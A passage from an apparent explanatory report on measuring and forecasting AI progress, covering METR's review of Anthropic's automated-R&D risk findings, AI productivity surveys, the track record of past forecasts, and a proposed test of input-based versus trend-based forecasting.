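Outsiders can estimate headcount and some uses of compute from public sources. For sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry totals. Outside access would also help, because companies and their reviewers can disagree about what the evidence shows. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

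To improve surveys, METR recommends asking managers about the value their staff produce. It also suggests taking AI access away from randomly chosen participants for a month, so that their answers about giving it up have consequences. METR hopes to survey the same people again. They estimated a value gain of 2x for March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027, so METR could compare that prediction with the gain they report in March 2027.

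A commenter on a Redwood Research post objected that "fraction of work done by AIs" does not account for how AI changes what work a company does. Any single percentage will have this problem. A laboratory could publish two versions, one weighted by 2025 hours and one by current hours. The first would show how much of the 2025 work AI has taken over, and the second how much of the current work people still do.

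### How past forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September.

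This record is a reason to give earlier dates more weight, but not to move every date forward by the same amount. Revenue and benchmark scores can beat expectations while research judgement lags behind, and 18 months is a short test for forecasts that reach into the 2030s.

Extrapolating capabilities directly gave accurate forecasts for a while. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that four leading models of 2025, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached the task lengths predicted by METR's trend only one to three months early. The trend then steepened. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, had a task-length horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, a 16-hour horizon should have taken another 18 months, but Mythos Preview reached it in about five.

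Extrapolation would also have missed the April 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's capability index. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. If the earlier pace was about half that, a straight line drawn in April 2024 would have been about 13 points too low two years later, or almost a year of progress at the new pace.

Forecasts built from inputs have a mixed record too. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed far slower software progress than later estimates, while Leopold Aschenbrenner's projection of training compute was roughly accurate after a year. The AI 2027 scenario combined an extrapolation of time horizons with a model of AI speeding up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts METR's finding at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. The scenario's creators had meanwhile moved their dates later and then earlier again.

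### Does splitting progress into inputs improve forecasts?

Nobody seems to have tested this. Todd compared groups of forecasters, not methods, and the people in each group probably used both methods. Studies that estimate software progress mostly check how well their formulas fit past models, not how well they predict later ones.

A test of the two methods would have shown little for most of the past decade, because their forecasts differ only when an input departs from its trend. The 2024 break in trend probably wouldn't have favoured either method, since neither would have predicted the rise of reasoning training from earlier data.

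Someone could now run a fair test of whether splitting progress into compute, data and algorithms improves forecasts. For each year since 2020, the tester would use only data available at the time to forecast the next one and two years, once by extending the past capability trend and once by using the split. Both methods would be scored on the same capability index, including how often the result fell inside each method's stated range. Testing each laboratory separately would help, because their compute has grown at different rates. If knowing a laboratory's compute plans helps predict when its models will depart from their own past trend, the split improves the forecast. The tester would need compute figures that separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, which the laboratories mostly don't publish.

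Whitfill and colleagues project that compute growth will slow from about 2028, which would provide a clearer test. If capability keeps rising at the old rate for several years after that, the forecasters who extrapolated the trend will have been right to ignore inputs such as compute.
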